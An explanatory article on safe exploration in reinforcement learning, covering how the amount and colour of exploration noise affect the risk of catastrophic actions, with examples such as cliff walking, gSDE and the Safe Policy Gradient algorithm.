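# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: how randomness and variance are controlled to avoid catastrophic actions

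## What is safe exploration, and why do learning agents act at random?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward after each one. The agent isn't told which actions are right, so it will try some bad ones as it learns. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping the harm from the agent's actions within stated limits, both while it learns and afterwards.

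For a long time the problem hardly mattered in practice, because agents were usually tested in video games, where they could restart after a fatal mistake. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), an ordinary deep reinforcement learning agent such as DQN, known for playing Atari games, makes on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff and dying. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues contrasted games with robot helicopters and industrial control systems, where one badly chosen action can destroy the agent or leave it in a state it cannot escape.

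### The learning problem

Suppose a two-legged robot is learning to walk beside a ledge. At each step it observes a state s (its joint angles, its speed, its distance from the edge), chooses an action a (where to put the next foot), receives a reward r and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends on physics the robot does not know. The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

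One run, from a starting position to a fall or a time limit, is an episode. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If the robot earns one point per step and γ is 0.99, a walk that never ends has a return of 100, and a walk that ends in a fall after twenty steps has a return of about 18. The fall therefore lowers the return by about 82 points. That number doesn't account for the broken hip joint or the danger to the person standing below the ledge unless a designer has included them in the reward. A catastrophic action is one whose harm is unacceptable even once, often because it is irreversible, and a finite loss of points represents such harm poorly.

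The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy draws the action from a probability distribution. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, J.

The robot observes the reward only for the step it takes. If it has found a slow shuffle that keeps it upright, nothing in its experience shows that a longer stride would earn more, and if it always repeats the best action it has found, it may shuffle forever. It therefore has to explore, which means trying actions that look worse on present evidence to learn their results. Exploration is inherently dangerous because the agent has less evidence about the consequences of these actions than about those of the actions it usually takes.

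### How agents randomise their actions

The simplest way to explore is to choose some actions at random. Many agents keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent picks uniformly among all actions with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q. With ten possible footsteps and ε = 0.1, each footstep has at least a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen every time the agent acts, including the one that leads over the edge, however low its estimated value. *Don't do it* (2022), a paper on adding safety rules to such agents, points out that without a check, the random action can damage the agent or others.

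Softmax sampling uses the estimates to set each action's probability, which is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. At τ = 1, an action whose estimate is five points below the best one is about 150 times less likely to be chosen than the best action. This helps once the agent has learned a low estimate for stepping over the edge. Before the robot's first fall, that estimate is a guess, and the protection depends on how accurate the guess is.

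Foot placement is really a continuous quantity, and for continuous actions the standard choice is a Gaussian policy. A function μ(s), nowadays usually a neural network, gives the mean action in state s, and the agent adds normally distributed noise to it:

a = μ(s) + η, with η drawn from N(0, σ²)

σ is the policy standard deviation. If μ(s) puts the foot in the middle of the path and σ is 3 centimetres, about two thirds of the steps land within 3 centimetres of the middle and about 95% within 6. A larger σ makes the agent try actions further from the mean more often. The bell curve never reaches zero, so even with a small σ, a step far from the middle is still possible.

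The formula above describes action-based exploration, in which the agent draws fresh noise for every action. In parameter-based exploration, the agent draws noise η once, at the start of an episode, and adds it to the policy's parameters θ, so it acts by μ(s; θ + η) until the episode ends. Action noise makes each of the robot's footsteps jitter independently, while parameter noise gives it a slightly altered gait that it follows without jitter. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes parameter-based exploration as more consistent, but difficult as the number of parameters grows.

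Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, give one definition for both kinds of noise. Their "white noise" is any random vector of dimension d with mean zero and an expected squared length of at most dσ², which the agent draws independently each time. This limit grows with d, which explains some of the difficulty with parameters. With σ = 0.1, the typical length of the noise vector is about 0.35 for a robot with 12 joints and 10 for a network with 10,000 parameters. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the same pair of definitions for problems with cost limits.

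All of this is undirected exploration, meaning that the noise doesn't depend on which actions are worth trying or which are dangerous. Other strategies gather information more efficiently, but that doesn't make them safer. R-max, an older algorithm, assumes that unexplored actions have high rewards and seeks them out, whether or not they are dangerous. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* raises the possibility that strategies which follow one exploratory plan over many steps could do more harm than random actions, since following a bad plan consistently can lead to worse outcomes.

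### The policy gradient

An agent with a Gaussian policy still needs a way to turn its random trials into a better μ. Policy gradient methods improve a policy by moving its parameters in the direction that raises expected return. In words: make each action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. In symbols:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · Gₜ ]

Gₜ is the discounted sum of the rewards from step t onwards, and E is the average over episodes that the current policy produces. ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the score function, the direction in which changing the parameters makes action aₜ more likely. The agent estimates the average from a batch of episodes, moves the parameters a small step in the direction of the estimate, and collects new episodes with the new policy.

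For the Gaussian policy the score with respect to the parameters of the mean has a simple form:

∇ log π(a | s; θ) = ((a − μ(s)) / σ²) · ∇μ(s)

If the robot's foot lands 2 centimetres farther from the ledge than the mean and the return is higher than usual for that state, the update moves the mean away from the ledge. If the return is lower than usual, the mean moves toward the ledge. Programmers normally subtract the usual return, called the baseline, from Gₜ, which makes the estimate less erratic without changing its average. The method compares what happened with what happens on average, so it needs actions that differ from the mean. With σ at zero, every action equals μ(s), and there are no deviations to learn from. Parameter-based methods apply the same idea to parameters instead of actions, weighting the score of the parameters drawn for the episode by the return of the whole episode.

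### Three quantities that go by the name of variance

The literature on this subject uses "variance" for different things, sometimes within a page, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about safety.

Policy variance, σ², is the spread of the agent's actions around their mean in a given state. Of these quantities, only policy variance is exploration noise. A designer can set it directly or let the agent learn it.

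The variance of the gradient estimate describes how much the computed ∇J would change if the agent collected a fresh batch of episodes under the same policy. Averaging over four times as many episodes cuts this variance to a quarter without changing the action noise σ. Reducing σ, however, can make the gradient estimate noisier, because computing the score involves dividing by σ².

The variance of the return measures how much the return differs from one episode to the next. Part of it comes from the policy's own randomness and part from the world. A robot with a deterministic policy will still have a varying return in gusty wind. Many authors have used this variance as a measure of risk. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reprints an example by Heger that shows why an average is not enough. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and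 another 310 + 2γ, so the ordinary criterion of maximizing expected return selects the first. In the worst case, however, the first yields only 44 + 2γ while the second still yields 310 + 2γ, so most people with an expensive robot would choose the second.

Low variance in the return does not prove safety, because a robot that walks off the ledge at the start of every episode gets about the same return each time.

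### Safety during learning and safety afterwards

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as the search for policies with high expected return in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" matters because a policy can be safe in deployment even if the training that produced it was not. Montenegro and colleagues describe a common practice in which engineers train a stochastic policy, then switch off the noise and deploy only the mean. A robot trained this way may walk steadily once deployed, and someone who cares only about the product will call it a success even if training wrecked forty prototypes.

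Safe exploration also requires the agent to limit harm while it learns. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) state this requirement formally: the policy πₙ that the agent uses in episode n must keep its expected cost within a budget d for every n from 1 to N. Cost here is a number that measures harm separately from reward. They accept poor performance during these episodes, but not poor safety.

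Few well-known algorithms come with such a guarantee. The 2024 review *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, lists separately whether each method has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training and after convergence. Of the eighteen algorithms it lists that learn by interaction under a limit on expected cumulative cost, one has the guarantee for training, several more have it only after convergence, and most have neither. An algorithm without a proof may still behave well in experiments, but the word "safe" in a paper's title doesn't show whether it applies to training or only to the period after convergence.

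If all the falls could happen in a simulator, the distinction would matter much less. Robotics does rely heavily on simulators, but they are wrong in places, and this discrepancy is called the sim-to-real gap. Wendl and colleagues model it by assuming that the true dynamics lie within some distance u(s, a) of the simulator's prediction, where u can vary with the state s and action a. For the walking robot, u might be small on dry concrete and large on wet gravel near the edge, where accuracy matters most. A policy that keeps a 5-centimetre margin in simulation may have no margin on the real gravel.

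An agent also has to learn outside the simulator when it must adapt to conditions it meets in use, such as a worn joint or a new load. And some fields lack a good enough simulator. Wachi and colleagues name medical treatment and planetary exploration as applications in which researchers try to enforce safety at every step of learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, and suggests learning about the dangers in simulation and then exploring more conservatively outside it.

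### What "safe" can mean

Requiring an agent to be safe throughout learning doesn't specify what it must avoid. The literature defines this in several ways, and a policy can satisfy one definition while failing another.

**No unsafe state.** The designer marks some states as forbidden, such as those where the robot is over the edge, and requires the probability of entering one during an episode to stay below a limit ξ. If ξ = 0, the agent must never enter a forbidden state. Related conditions must hold at every time step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm's torque limit, because exceeding it once can ruin the hardware.

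**Limited expected cost.** Each state and action has a cost, and the expected total per episode must stay under a budget. A Markov decision process with such budgets is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A budget of 0.01 falls per episode allows an average of one fall per hundred episodes. If the cost is the undiscounted number of visits to forbidden states, capping the expected number also caps the probability of any visit, because that probability cannot exceed the expected number. But a low probability of a visit doesn't guarantee a low expected number of visits. A robot that enters forbidden states in 1% of episodes, but spends fifty steps there each time, has an expected number of 0.5 per episode.

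Some methods limit **tail risk**, the risk of rare but very bad outcomes, because averages hide rare disasters. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level 5% is the average cost over the worst 5% of episodes. If 99 out of 100 episodes have zero cost and one has a cost of 100, the mean cost is 1, while the CVaR at 5% is 20.

**Ability to return.** Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes ergodicity, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a robot stuck at the bottom of a ravine. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), whose work Wachi and colleagues describe, dropped it and instead required that the agent remain able to get back to its safe initial state. Under this definition of safety, the robot may fall and suffer minor damage, provided it can still return.

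Safety can mean **no loss of performance**, where an update is safe if it does not lower the expected return, either with certainty (monotonic improvement) or with high probability. This protects a policy that already works, but a bad starting policy can stay bad. Because the guarantee concerns expected return, it does not directly limit what happens in a single episode.

A robot that never moves passes nearly all of these tests, so each must be paired with a requirement that the agent learn. In their strongest form, the two requirements can be impossible to meet together. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) presents what it calls a fundamental negative result for environments where it always remains possible for the agent to be destroyed. An agent guaranteed to eventually become optimal in every environment of a very broad class must keep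 exploring, and in these environments it ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The paper advises researchers to first specify what they want from safe exploration, because the familiar goals are unsuitable.

### How researchers have divided the field

García and Fernández's 2015 survey gave the subject its first widely used classification, which divides methods into two groups. Methods in the first group change the objective. The agent may maximise its worst-case return, weigh return against a measure of risk such as variance, or maximise return subject to constraints. The remaining methods in this group use criteria from finance, such as value-at-risk. Methods in the second group keep the objective and change the exploration process, because they are meant to replace rules like ε-greedy, which García and Fernández call "blind to the risk of actions". Most of these methods use outside knowledge,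 in the form of initial information, demonstrations or a teacher's advice. A smaller number use a risk measure to decide which actions to try. The two groups overlap, as García and Fernández acknowledge, since an agent with a different objective will also explore differently.

In one of their examples, the winner of a 2009 helicopter-control competition avoided many crashes by starting its search from neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies. Worst-case learning did less well in another example. It was extremely pessimistic when Gaskett tested it in 2003 in a grid world with a cliff and random disturbances.

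A year after the survey, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* introduced a wider audience to safe exploration as one of a handful of practical safety problems, and arguably the most studied. Engineers at the time often hard-coded a way to avoid disaster, such as making a helicopter climb automatically whenever it came too near the ground. That works if there are few ways to fail and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. The paper also discussed asking a person to approve risky actions, and the problem that an agent may explore too often or too fast for anyone to judge. Its other suggestions included letting the agent explore freely within a region where it could recover from even the worst action. Few existing methods had been tried with deep neural networks by then.

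Kushwaha and colleagues report that the constrained formulation, one branch among several in 2015, is now the most common, and that recent algorithms enforce the constraints explicitly during learning, through adjustable penalties, limits on the size of each policy update, or monitors that check actions. But in 2026, Wendl and colleagues still find that methods with proofs of safety often struggle with complex tasks, while methods that scale to such tasks typically fail to keep the agent safe as it learns.

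## How does exploration noise lead to catastrophic actions?

A learning agent takes so many actions that a tiny risk on each one can add up to a near-certain accident. Suppose each action has probability p of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The agent gets through one action safely with probability 1 − p, and through T actions with probability (1 − p)^T, so the probability of at least one disaster is

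P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

If p is 1 in 10,000, the risk is about 1% over a hundred actions, 63% over ten thousand and more than 99% over fifty thousand. Training often takes more actions than that. The simulated experiments in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* ran for a million steps each. At 30 commands a second, the rate for one of the real robots in the same paper, a million commands take a little over nine hours.

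### How much noise a given margin allows

For a Gaussian policy, the probability p that a sampled action crosses the dangerous boundary depends on the policy's standard deviation σ and the distance from the mean action to the boundary. If actions are measured on a scale where the mean is 0 and the boundary is 1, the boundary lies 1/σ standard deviations from the mean. Then p = 1 − Φ(1/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

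| σ | Chance of crossing, per action | Chance of at least one crossing in a million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | practically certain |
| 0.25 | 3 in 100,000 | practically certain |
| 0.2 | 3 in 10 million | 25% |
| 0.15 | 1 in 77 billion | about 1 in 77,000 |

At σ = 0.5, the agent has a 50% chance of crossing within its first 30 actions. At σ = 0.2, an engineer could watch it for days without seeing a crossing, even though the chance of one over the whole run is still 25%.

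The calculation also works backwards, from an acceptable total risk to the largest σ that respects it. Call the risk budget δ and the distance from the mean to the boundary m. Each action is safe with probability Φ(m/σ), so the agent needs Φ(m/σ)^T ≥ 1 − δ. Taking the T-th root and inverting Φ gives an upper bound on σ:

σ ≤ m / Φ⁻¹((1 − δ)^(1/T))

With m = 1, a budget of 1% and a million actions, p can be at most about 1 in 100 million. The boundary must then be at least 5.6 standard deviations away, so σ can be at most about 0.18. This bound changes slowly with the length of training because the tails of the bell curve thin out so fast. It is 0.23 for a thousand actions and 0.15 for a billion. However, it is directly proportional to the margin. If a walking robot's foot lands 5 centimetres from a ledge, σ can be at most about 0.9 centimetres. With a σ of 3 centimetres, the robot would step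 over the edge about once in every twenty steps.

Engineers can use the bound only if they know the margin. If they know exactly where the boundary is, they can also clip the action there, which removes the tail. In most problems where exploration is dangerous, the boundary varies from state to state and the agent isn't told where it is.

It also assumes that the mean action is where the designer thinks it is. Suppose σ is set at the limit for a margin of 1, and a bad policy update then moves the mean 0.2 units towards the boundary. The risk over a million actions rises from 1% to about 97%. Early in training, when the mean is little more than a guess, an error of that size would not be unusual.

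Whether the noise is independent across actions matters much less. Even if it is correlated, the probability of at least one crossing is at most T × p, and setting p = δ/T gives almost the same σ as independence does. But this bound only covers harm from a single action, and harm can also come from a series of small deviations that would each be harmless alone.

### Cliff walking

Depending on its learning rule, an agent may learn to keep its distance from a boundary that its own noise could carry it across. Sutton and Barto (2018) show this with a small puzzle in the *Q-learning* section of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook.

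In the code for the puzzle published in *Numerical Computing with Python*, the agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The start is the bottom left corner, the goal is the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that a move into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route goes up one square, right eleven squares along the cliff edge and down into the goal, for a return of −13. A route along the top row takes 17 moves.

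The agent follows the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, so each of the four moves has a 2.5% chance of being picked at random. On the edge route, the agent can fall if it randomly moves right from the start or down from any of ten squares along the edge. Its chance of falling on one crossing is therefore 1 − 0.975¹¹, or about 24%, ignoring detours in which other random moves keep it on the edge for longer. From any given square in the top row, the agent would need three consecutive random moves down to fall, and the probability of that is about 1.6 in 100,000.

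Q-learning and SARSA are two rules for updating the estimates Q(s, a), and they differ in one term. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, Q-learning moves Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. SARSA moves it towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. The name spells out the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning values the next state as if the agent will behave perfectly from then on. SARSA values it according to what the agent really does, random moves included.

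Take a square on the edge with ten moves left to the goal. Moving right is worth −10. Moving up or left wastes two moves and is worth −12. Moving down costs 100 and a fresh start, so −113. Q-learning takes the best of these and values the square at −10. SARSA, on average, weights them by how often the agent chooses them:

0.925 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−12) + 0.025 × (−113) ≈ −12.7

The agent's own randomness lowers the square's estimated value by 2.7 points. Each of the ten edge squares has a similar penalty, while the top route takes only four extra moves, so the detour is better for an agent that will keep acting at random.

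Sutton and Barto report that Q-learning settles on the edge path and keeps falling off it, while SARSA learns the longer path through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward during training. The edge path is still the better policy for an agent without noise. SARSA avoids it only because of the noise, so if ε shrinks gradually to zero, both methods end up with the edge path.

SARSA isn't strictly a safe exploration method, though, because the agent doesn't know about the cliff in advance and has to fall off it to learn that the detour is better.

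The chance of a random action at each step adds up over a long path, which slows learning as well as causing accidents. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration* (Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis, 2026) describes an agent that must cross a frozen lake by the only safe path and already knows the first part of it. To learn more, the agent has to repeat the known part without a slip before it experiments. With a constant ε it rarely manages this. If the known part is 50 steps long, ε is 0.1 and there are four possible moves, it completes that part without deviating about 2% of the time. Most of its accidents therefore happen on the part it has already learned. The paper proposes making the spread of the actions proportional to the agent's uncertainty about its policy in each state, so that it acts almost deterministically on the familiar part. This removes needless falls, but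 it also concentrates the noise in the states the agent knows least about, where the margin for error is most likely to be unknown.

### Noise that persists from one action to the next

In cliff walking, a single bad action causes the harm. Suppose instead that noise shifts the walking robot sideways by about 1 centimetre at each step (σ = 1 centimetre), that the ledge is 50 centimetres away, and that the robot hasn't yet learned to steer back to the middle of the path. No single step is dangerous, but the shifts can add up and take the robot over the ledge.

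If the agent draws the noise independently at every step, shifts to the left and right largely cancel. The standard deviation of the total shift grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 10 centimetres after 100 steps, when the chance that the robot is past the ledge is about 3 in 10 million. If the agent instead draws one shift at the start of the episode and repeats it, the shifts don't cancel. The standard deviation after 100 steps is then 1 metre, and the chance of being past the ledge is 31%. If the correlation between the noise on one step and the next is 0.9, and fades geometrically after that, the standard deviation is about 41 centimetres and the chance is 11%. The value of σ is the same in all three cases, so the upper bound derived earlier is also the same.

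Independent noise has a different drawback on real machines. It makes the commands jump from one instant to the next, so the robot shakes. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, by Raffin, Kober and Stulp, describes a test of independent noise on a robot neck moved by four tendons. They had to stop the run early because the rapid changes in the commands, rather than any single command, were wearing the tendons against their bearings and would have broken them. The shaking also produced little exploration, since a heavy mechanism smooths out fast changes and successive perturbations may cancel before the robot has gone anywhere new.

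Their remedy, generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE), replaces the random jolts with a random function of the state:

a = μ(s) + θ_ε · z(s)

Here z(s) is the features that the last layer of the policy network computes from the state, and θ_ε is a matrix of random numbers that the agent redraws every n steps. Between draws, the same state produces the same deviation and similar states produce similar deviations, so the robot moves smoothly. Setting n = 1 gives ordinary independent noise, while setting n to the episode length gives something close to a 2008 method that explored poorly in long episodes because the deviation for a given state never changed within an episode.

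They compared these options on four simulated walking and running tasks, using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that learns a stochastic policy and gives it a bonus for staying random. Their "continuity cost" measures how much the action changes from one step to the next during training, from 0 for a constant output to 100 for an action that leaps between its limits every time. The results for two of the tasks, averaged over ten runs, were:

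| Exploration | Ant: return | Ant: continuity cost | Hopper: return | Hopper: continuity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2600 | 2.0 | 1661 | 1.8 |
| Independent noise | 3394 | 5.1 | 2434 | 3.6 |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise | 2849 | 2.3 | 2200 | 2.1 |
| Parameter noise | 3294 | 2.1 | 1685 | 2.2 |
| gSDE, redrawn every 8 steps | 3459 | 3.9 | 2646 | 2.4 |
| gSDE, redrawn every episode | 3044 | 2.6 | 2503 | 1.8 |

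Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise is the intermediate case from the ledge example, where the correlation fades over time. It was smooth but lowered returns somewhat on both tasks. Redrawing gSDE's noise every 8 steps caused less shaking than independent noise and gave returns at least as high, although on a third task, HalfCheetah, independent noise had a slightly higher average return (2994 against 2850).

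With gSDE, the tendon-driven neck trained for two hours and then followed a test path with average errors under 3 millimetres and 3 degrees. A four-legged robot learned to walk in about 8 hours, and a radio-controlled car learned to drive round a track in under 30 minutes, both without a simulator. These 2020 results are better evidence about wear than about accidents. Continuity cost measures roughness, so a robot that walked smoothly off a ledge would still score well. The car had a safety driver, whose interventions ended the episode.

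### Coloured noise

Later work put independent and persistent noise on a single scale. A noise signal mixes slow and fast fluctuations, and in coloured noise the power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β. When β = 0, all frequencies have equal power and the noise is white, meaning independent from step to step. When β = 2, slow fluctuations dominate and the noise is red. Pink noise, with β = 1, is halfway between.

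In *Pink Noise Is All You Need*, Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues (2023) tested these colours with the algorithms SAC and MPO. Pink noise did significantly better than white and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise across a wide range of environments, and they recommended it as the default for continuous control.

*Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (López, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why moderately correlated noise might work best, using a point steered only by noise inside a closed square. White noise left the point near the centre, while red noise tended to leave it stuck at the edges. Across 12 simulated environments, moderately correlated noise had the best average scores, and red and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise had the worst. The best scheme slowly raised β from 0.7 to 0.9 during training, copying a trend measured in videos of four babies, but it beat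 white noise in only 56% of paired runs. The best noise colour also depends on the size of the space, with white suiting a smaller one and red a larger one. The edges of the square only stop the point, but if crossing them were catastrophic, the noise that explored furthest would also cause the most catastrophes.

López and Cruz (2026) measured this trade-off in *Fade to...Red?*. They drove a simulated robot arm with noise alone, in episodes of 50 steps, and recorded how far the gripper strayed from its starting point. The maximum distance averaged 24.5 centimetres with white noise, 47.0 with pink and 61.4 with red. Jerk, a measure of how abruptly the commands change, fell from 2.35 with white noise to 0.12 with red. All the colours had the same spread at each step, so the gripper strayed two and a half times as far with red noise as with white without any increase in σ. They warn that strongly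 correlated noise can drive a robot into the limits of its workspace.

They then trained agents on four manipulation tasks, 6,000 runs in all. Agents using red noise learned about as well as those using pink noise, and reached the same final success rate as those using white noise with about a third of the jerk. They recommend red noise as the default for this kind of robot learning, contrary to both earlier findings. Part of the disagreement comes from the set-up. Their episodes lasted 50 or 100 steps, compared with up to 1,000 in the usual benchmarks, and they removed the slowest fluctuations so that red noise could not turn into a constant push. gSDE did worst on learning, but they redrew its random matrix only once per episode, and a different setting had given the best return in 2020.

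The comparison measured learning speed, final success and jerk, but not collisions, and a simulated arm pressed against its limit suffers no damage. López and Cruz also leave it to future work to confirm the benefits on a physical robot. Their case for red noise is therefore strong when the workspace is open and wear is the main concern, but much weaker when the robot is near a person or a ledge.

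The effect of exploration noise depends on how long it lasts as well as on its colour. In a robot navigation task described in *Latent Telepathy* (2026), the success rate was 0.51 with correlated sideways noise during the first 40 of 600 steps, and 0.10 when the same kind of noise ran through the whole episode.

A theoretical result helps explain why averages can hide these effects. In *Pink Noise LQR*, Hollenstein, Zaric and colleagues (2024) analysed systems with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. For a given linear policy, the expected path is the same whatever the colour of the noise, because deviations to either side cancel out. But noise does change the expected cost, and near the goal, where little else contributes to the cost, it changes which policy is best. SARSA's detour is an example of the same effect on a grid.

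### Falls and breakages in recent experiments

Few experiments vary the amount of noise and count the accidents. *SafeExplorer* (2026) includes one on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A recovery controller takes over when the runner is in trouble. *SafeExplorer* added Gaussian noise to every action, including the recovery actions. During training, the runner fell an average of 164 times without added noise, 182 times at σ = 0.05, 388 times at 0.10 and 1,659 times at 0.20.

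As noise increased, falls rose slowly at first and then steeply, as the Gaussian calculation would predict, but the runs varied widely. The standard deviation across the ten runs was 211 falls without added noise and 1,807 at the highest setting, so the difference between the two lowest settings isn't meaningful. The noise also disrupted the recovery actions, which would itself add falls. The experiment supports the claim that a lot of noise causes a lot of falls, but it can't establish the value of σ at which noise becomes a problem.

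*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged, 1.2-kilogram robot built for researchers who normally work in simulation. The team trained it from scratch with a version of SARSA at ε = 0.255, far noisier than the cliff-walking agent. The robot chose a movement every half second for 80 minutes, so about 2,400 of its roughly 9,600 choices were random. In all five trials it was walking within about an hour, at 2 to 4 centimetres a second. It also learned to walk with SAC, for which the team cut the opening phase of purely random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000, or about four minutes, partly because random actions could damage the robot.

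If one in a thousand random choices could have wrecked the robot, each trial with SARSA would have had about a 90% chance of wrecking it. The robot survived because its builders had made such choices very rare. They gave it oversized motors and joint limits that keep the legs from hitting each other, and it can keep walking if it rolls onto its back. Even so, the feet wore through until the builders added rubbery socks, and a leg broke during the experiments, possibly because of a missing screw. They replaced the leg within ten minutes and continued the experiments.

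## Why can too little randomness make learning unsafe?

The upper limit on σ in the last section protects the agent only while its mean action stays the same. Learning changes the mean, and in a policy gradient method a smaller σ can make those changes larger and more erratic. A walking robot with very little noise in its steps will almost never step off a ledge by chance, but if a bad update puts its mean action past the edge, it will step off nearly every time.

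### The Gaussian score

Take a single state and a one-dimensional action. The logarithm of the Gaussian density is

log π(a) = −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) − log σ − ½ log(2π)

Only the first term contains μ, so the score, which is the derivative with respect to μ, is

(a − μ)/σ²

Its average is zero, because actions fall evenly on both sides of the mean. Its mean square is

E[(a − μ)²]/σ⁴ = σ²/σ⁴ = 1/σ²

The typical size of the score is therefore 1/σ, which is 2 at σ = 0.5 and 20 at σ = 0.05. When the bell curve is narrow, a small shift of its centre greatly changes the probability of each action.

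The policy gradient multiplies this score by the return. Suppose that near the mean the return is g(a − μ) + w. Here g is the slope the agent wants to find, and w is everything else that makes returns differ, such as gusts of wind, with mean zero and variance v. Each episode then gives one estimate of g:

[g(a − μ) + w] · (a − μ)/σ²

The average of this estimate is g for any σ, and its variance is 2g² + v/σ². The agent is comparing the returns of actions that are roughly σ apart. As σ shrinks, the difference between those returns shrinks too, but the noise from the wind stays the same. If σ is 10 times smaller, the agent can need 100 times as many episodes for the same accuracy.

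If w were always zero, the variance would be 2g² and σ wouldn't matter. That would require a perfect baseline and an environment without chance events. Errors in the baseline add to w, as the wind does, so agents rarely get this benefit in full.

Suppose w has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the robot averages 25 episodes per update with a step size of 0.01. The random error in the mean μ after one update then has a standard deviation of 0.01 × 10/(5σ), which is 0.04 at σ = 0.5 and 0.4 at σ = 0.05. If the ledge is 1 unit away, three unlucky updates in a row could carry μ over it when σ = 0.05.

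### Smoothing policies and the largest safe step

A smaller step size would prevent this. In *Smoothing policies and safe policy gradients*, Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2022) work out how small it must be for monotonic improvement, meaning that no update lowers the expected return J. They require this because performance goes up and down during training with most reinforcement learning algorithms, so an agent can pass through dangerous policies on its way to a good one.

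The gradient gives the slope of J at the current parameters θ, and the slope may change before the update is complete. The smoothness constant L limits how fast it can change:

‖∇J(θ′) − ∇J(θ)‖ ≤ L‖θ′ − θ‖ for any θ and θ′

It follows that an update Δθ changes the expected return by at least the gain that the slope predicts, minus a penalty for curvature:

J(θ + Δθ) − J(θ) ≥ Δθ · ∇J(θ) − (L/2)‖Δθ‖²

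If the agent moves along the gradient with step size α, so that Δθ = α∇J(θ), the guaranteed gain is

(α − α²L/2) ‖∇J(θ)‖²

This is positive for any α below 2/L and largest at α = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇J(θ)‖²/(2L). A step above 2/L may overshoot the peak and end at a lower J(θ).

L depends on the policy. Papini and colleagues call a class of policies "smoothing" if three averages over actions stay below fixed constants, in every state and for every value of the parameters. These are the averages of the length of the score, of its square, and of the size of the second derivative of log π. A Gaussian policy qualifies if its mean is a weighted sum of features of the state and the feature vector has length at most M. By the derivation above, the mean square of its score is at most M²/σ², and the second derivative has the same limit. If rewards lie between −R and R, then, using a sharper constant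 that Yuan and colleagues found in 2021,

L = 2M²R / (σ²(1 − γ)²)

The formula has no terms for the environment's physics. The ledge can be arbitrarily sharp because the noise in the policy averages over it.

The step 1/L is proportional to σ². With M = R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the values are:

| σ | Smoothness constant L | Step 1/L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 0.00125 |
| 0.05 | 80,000 | 0.0000125 |

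Cutting σ from 0.5 to 0.05 makes the allowed step size 100 times smaller. If an engineer tunes the step size at σ = 0.5 and later lowers σ to 0.05, perhaps to make the robot safer, without retuning the step size, it will exceed even the looser limit of 2/L by a factor of 50. The next update may still be harmless, since L describes the worst case, but the guarantee no longer holds.

The formula does not cover neural networks, whose features change as they learn. For them, L would also depend on how sharply the network's output changes with its weights, and Papini and colleagues offer only a preliminary analysis of this case. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a popular algorithm for training neural networks, starts from a similar lower bound on improvement, but Papini and colleagues point out that its practical version uses approximations and so loses the strict guarantee.

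### Safe Policy Gradient

The agent has to estimate ∇J from N episodes. For a Gaussian policy, Papini and colleagues show that with probability 1 − δ the error of the estimate is at most ε/√N, where ε is proportional to 1/σ. The agent therefore needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/σ² to keep this bound constant, as in the example with the wind.

The Safe Policy Gradient (SPG) algorithm uses a bound on the error of its gradient estimate ĝ to decide when it has enough data. The agent recomputes ĝ as it collects episodes with its current policy. It stops when the error bound is no more than half the length of ĝ, which happens when the number of episodes N reaches 4ε²/‖ĝ‖². It then moves the parameters along ĝ with a step of 1/(2L), discards the data and starts again.

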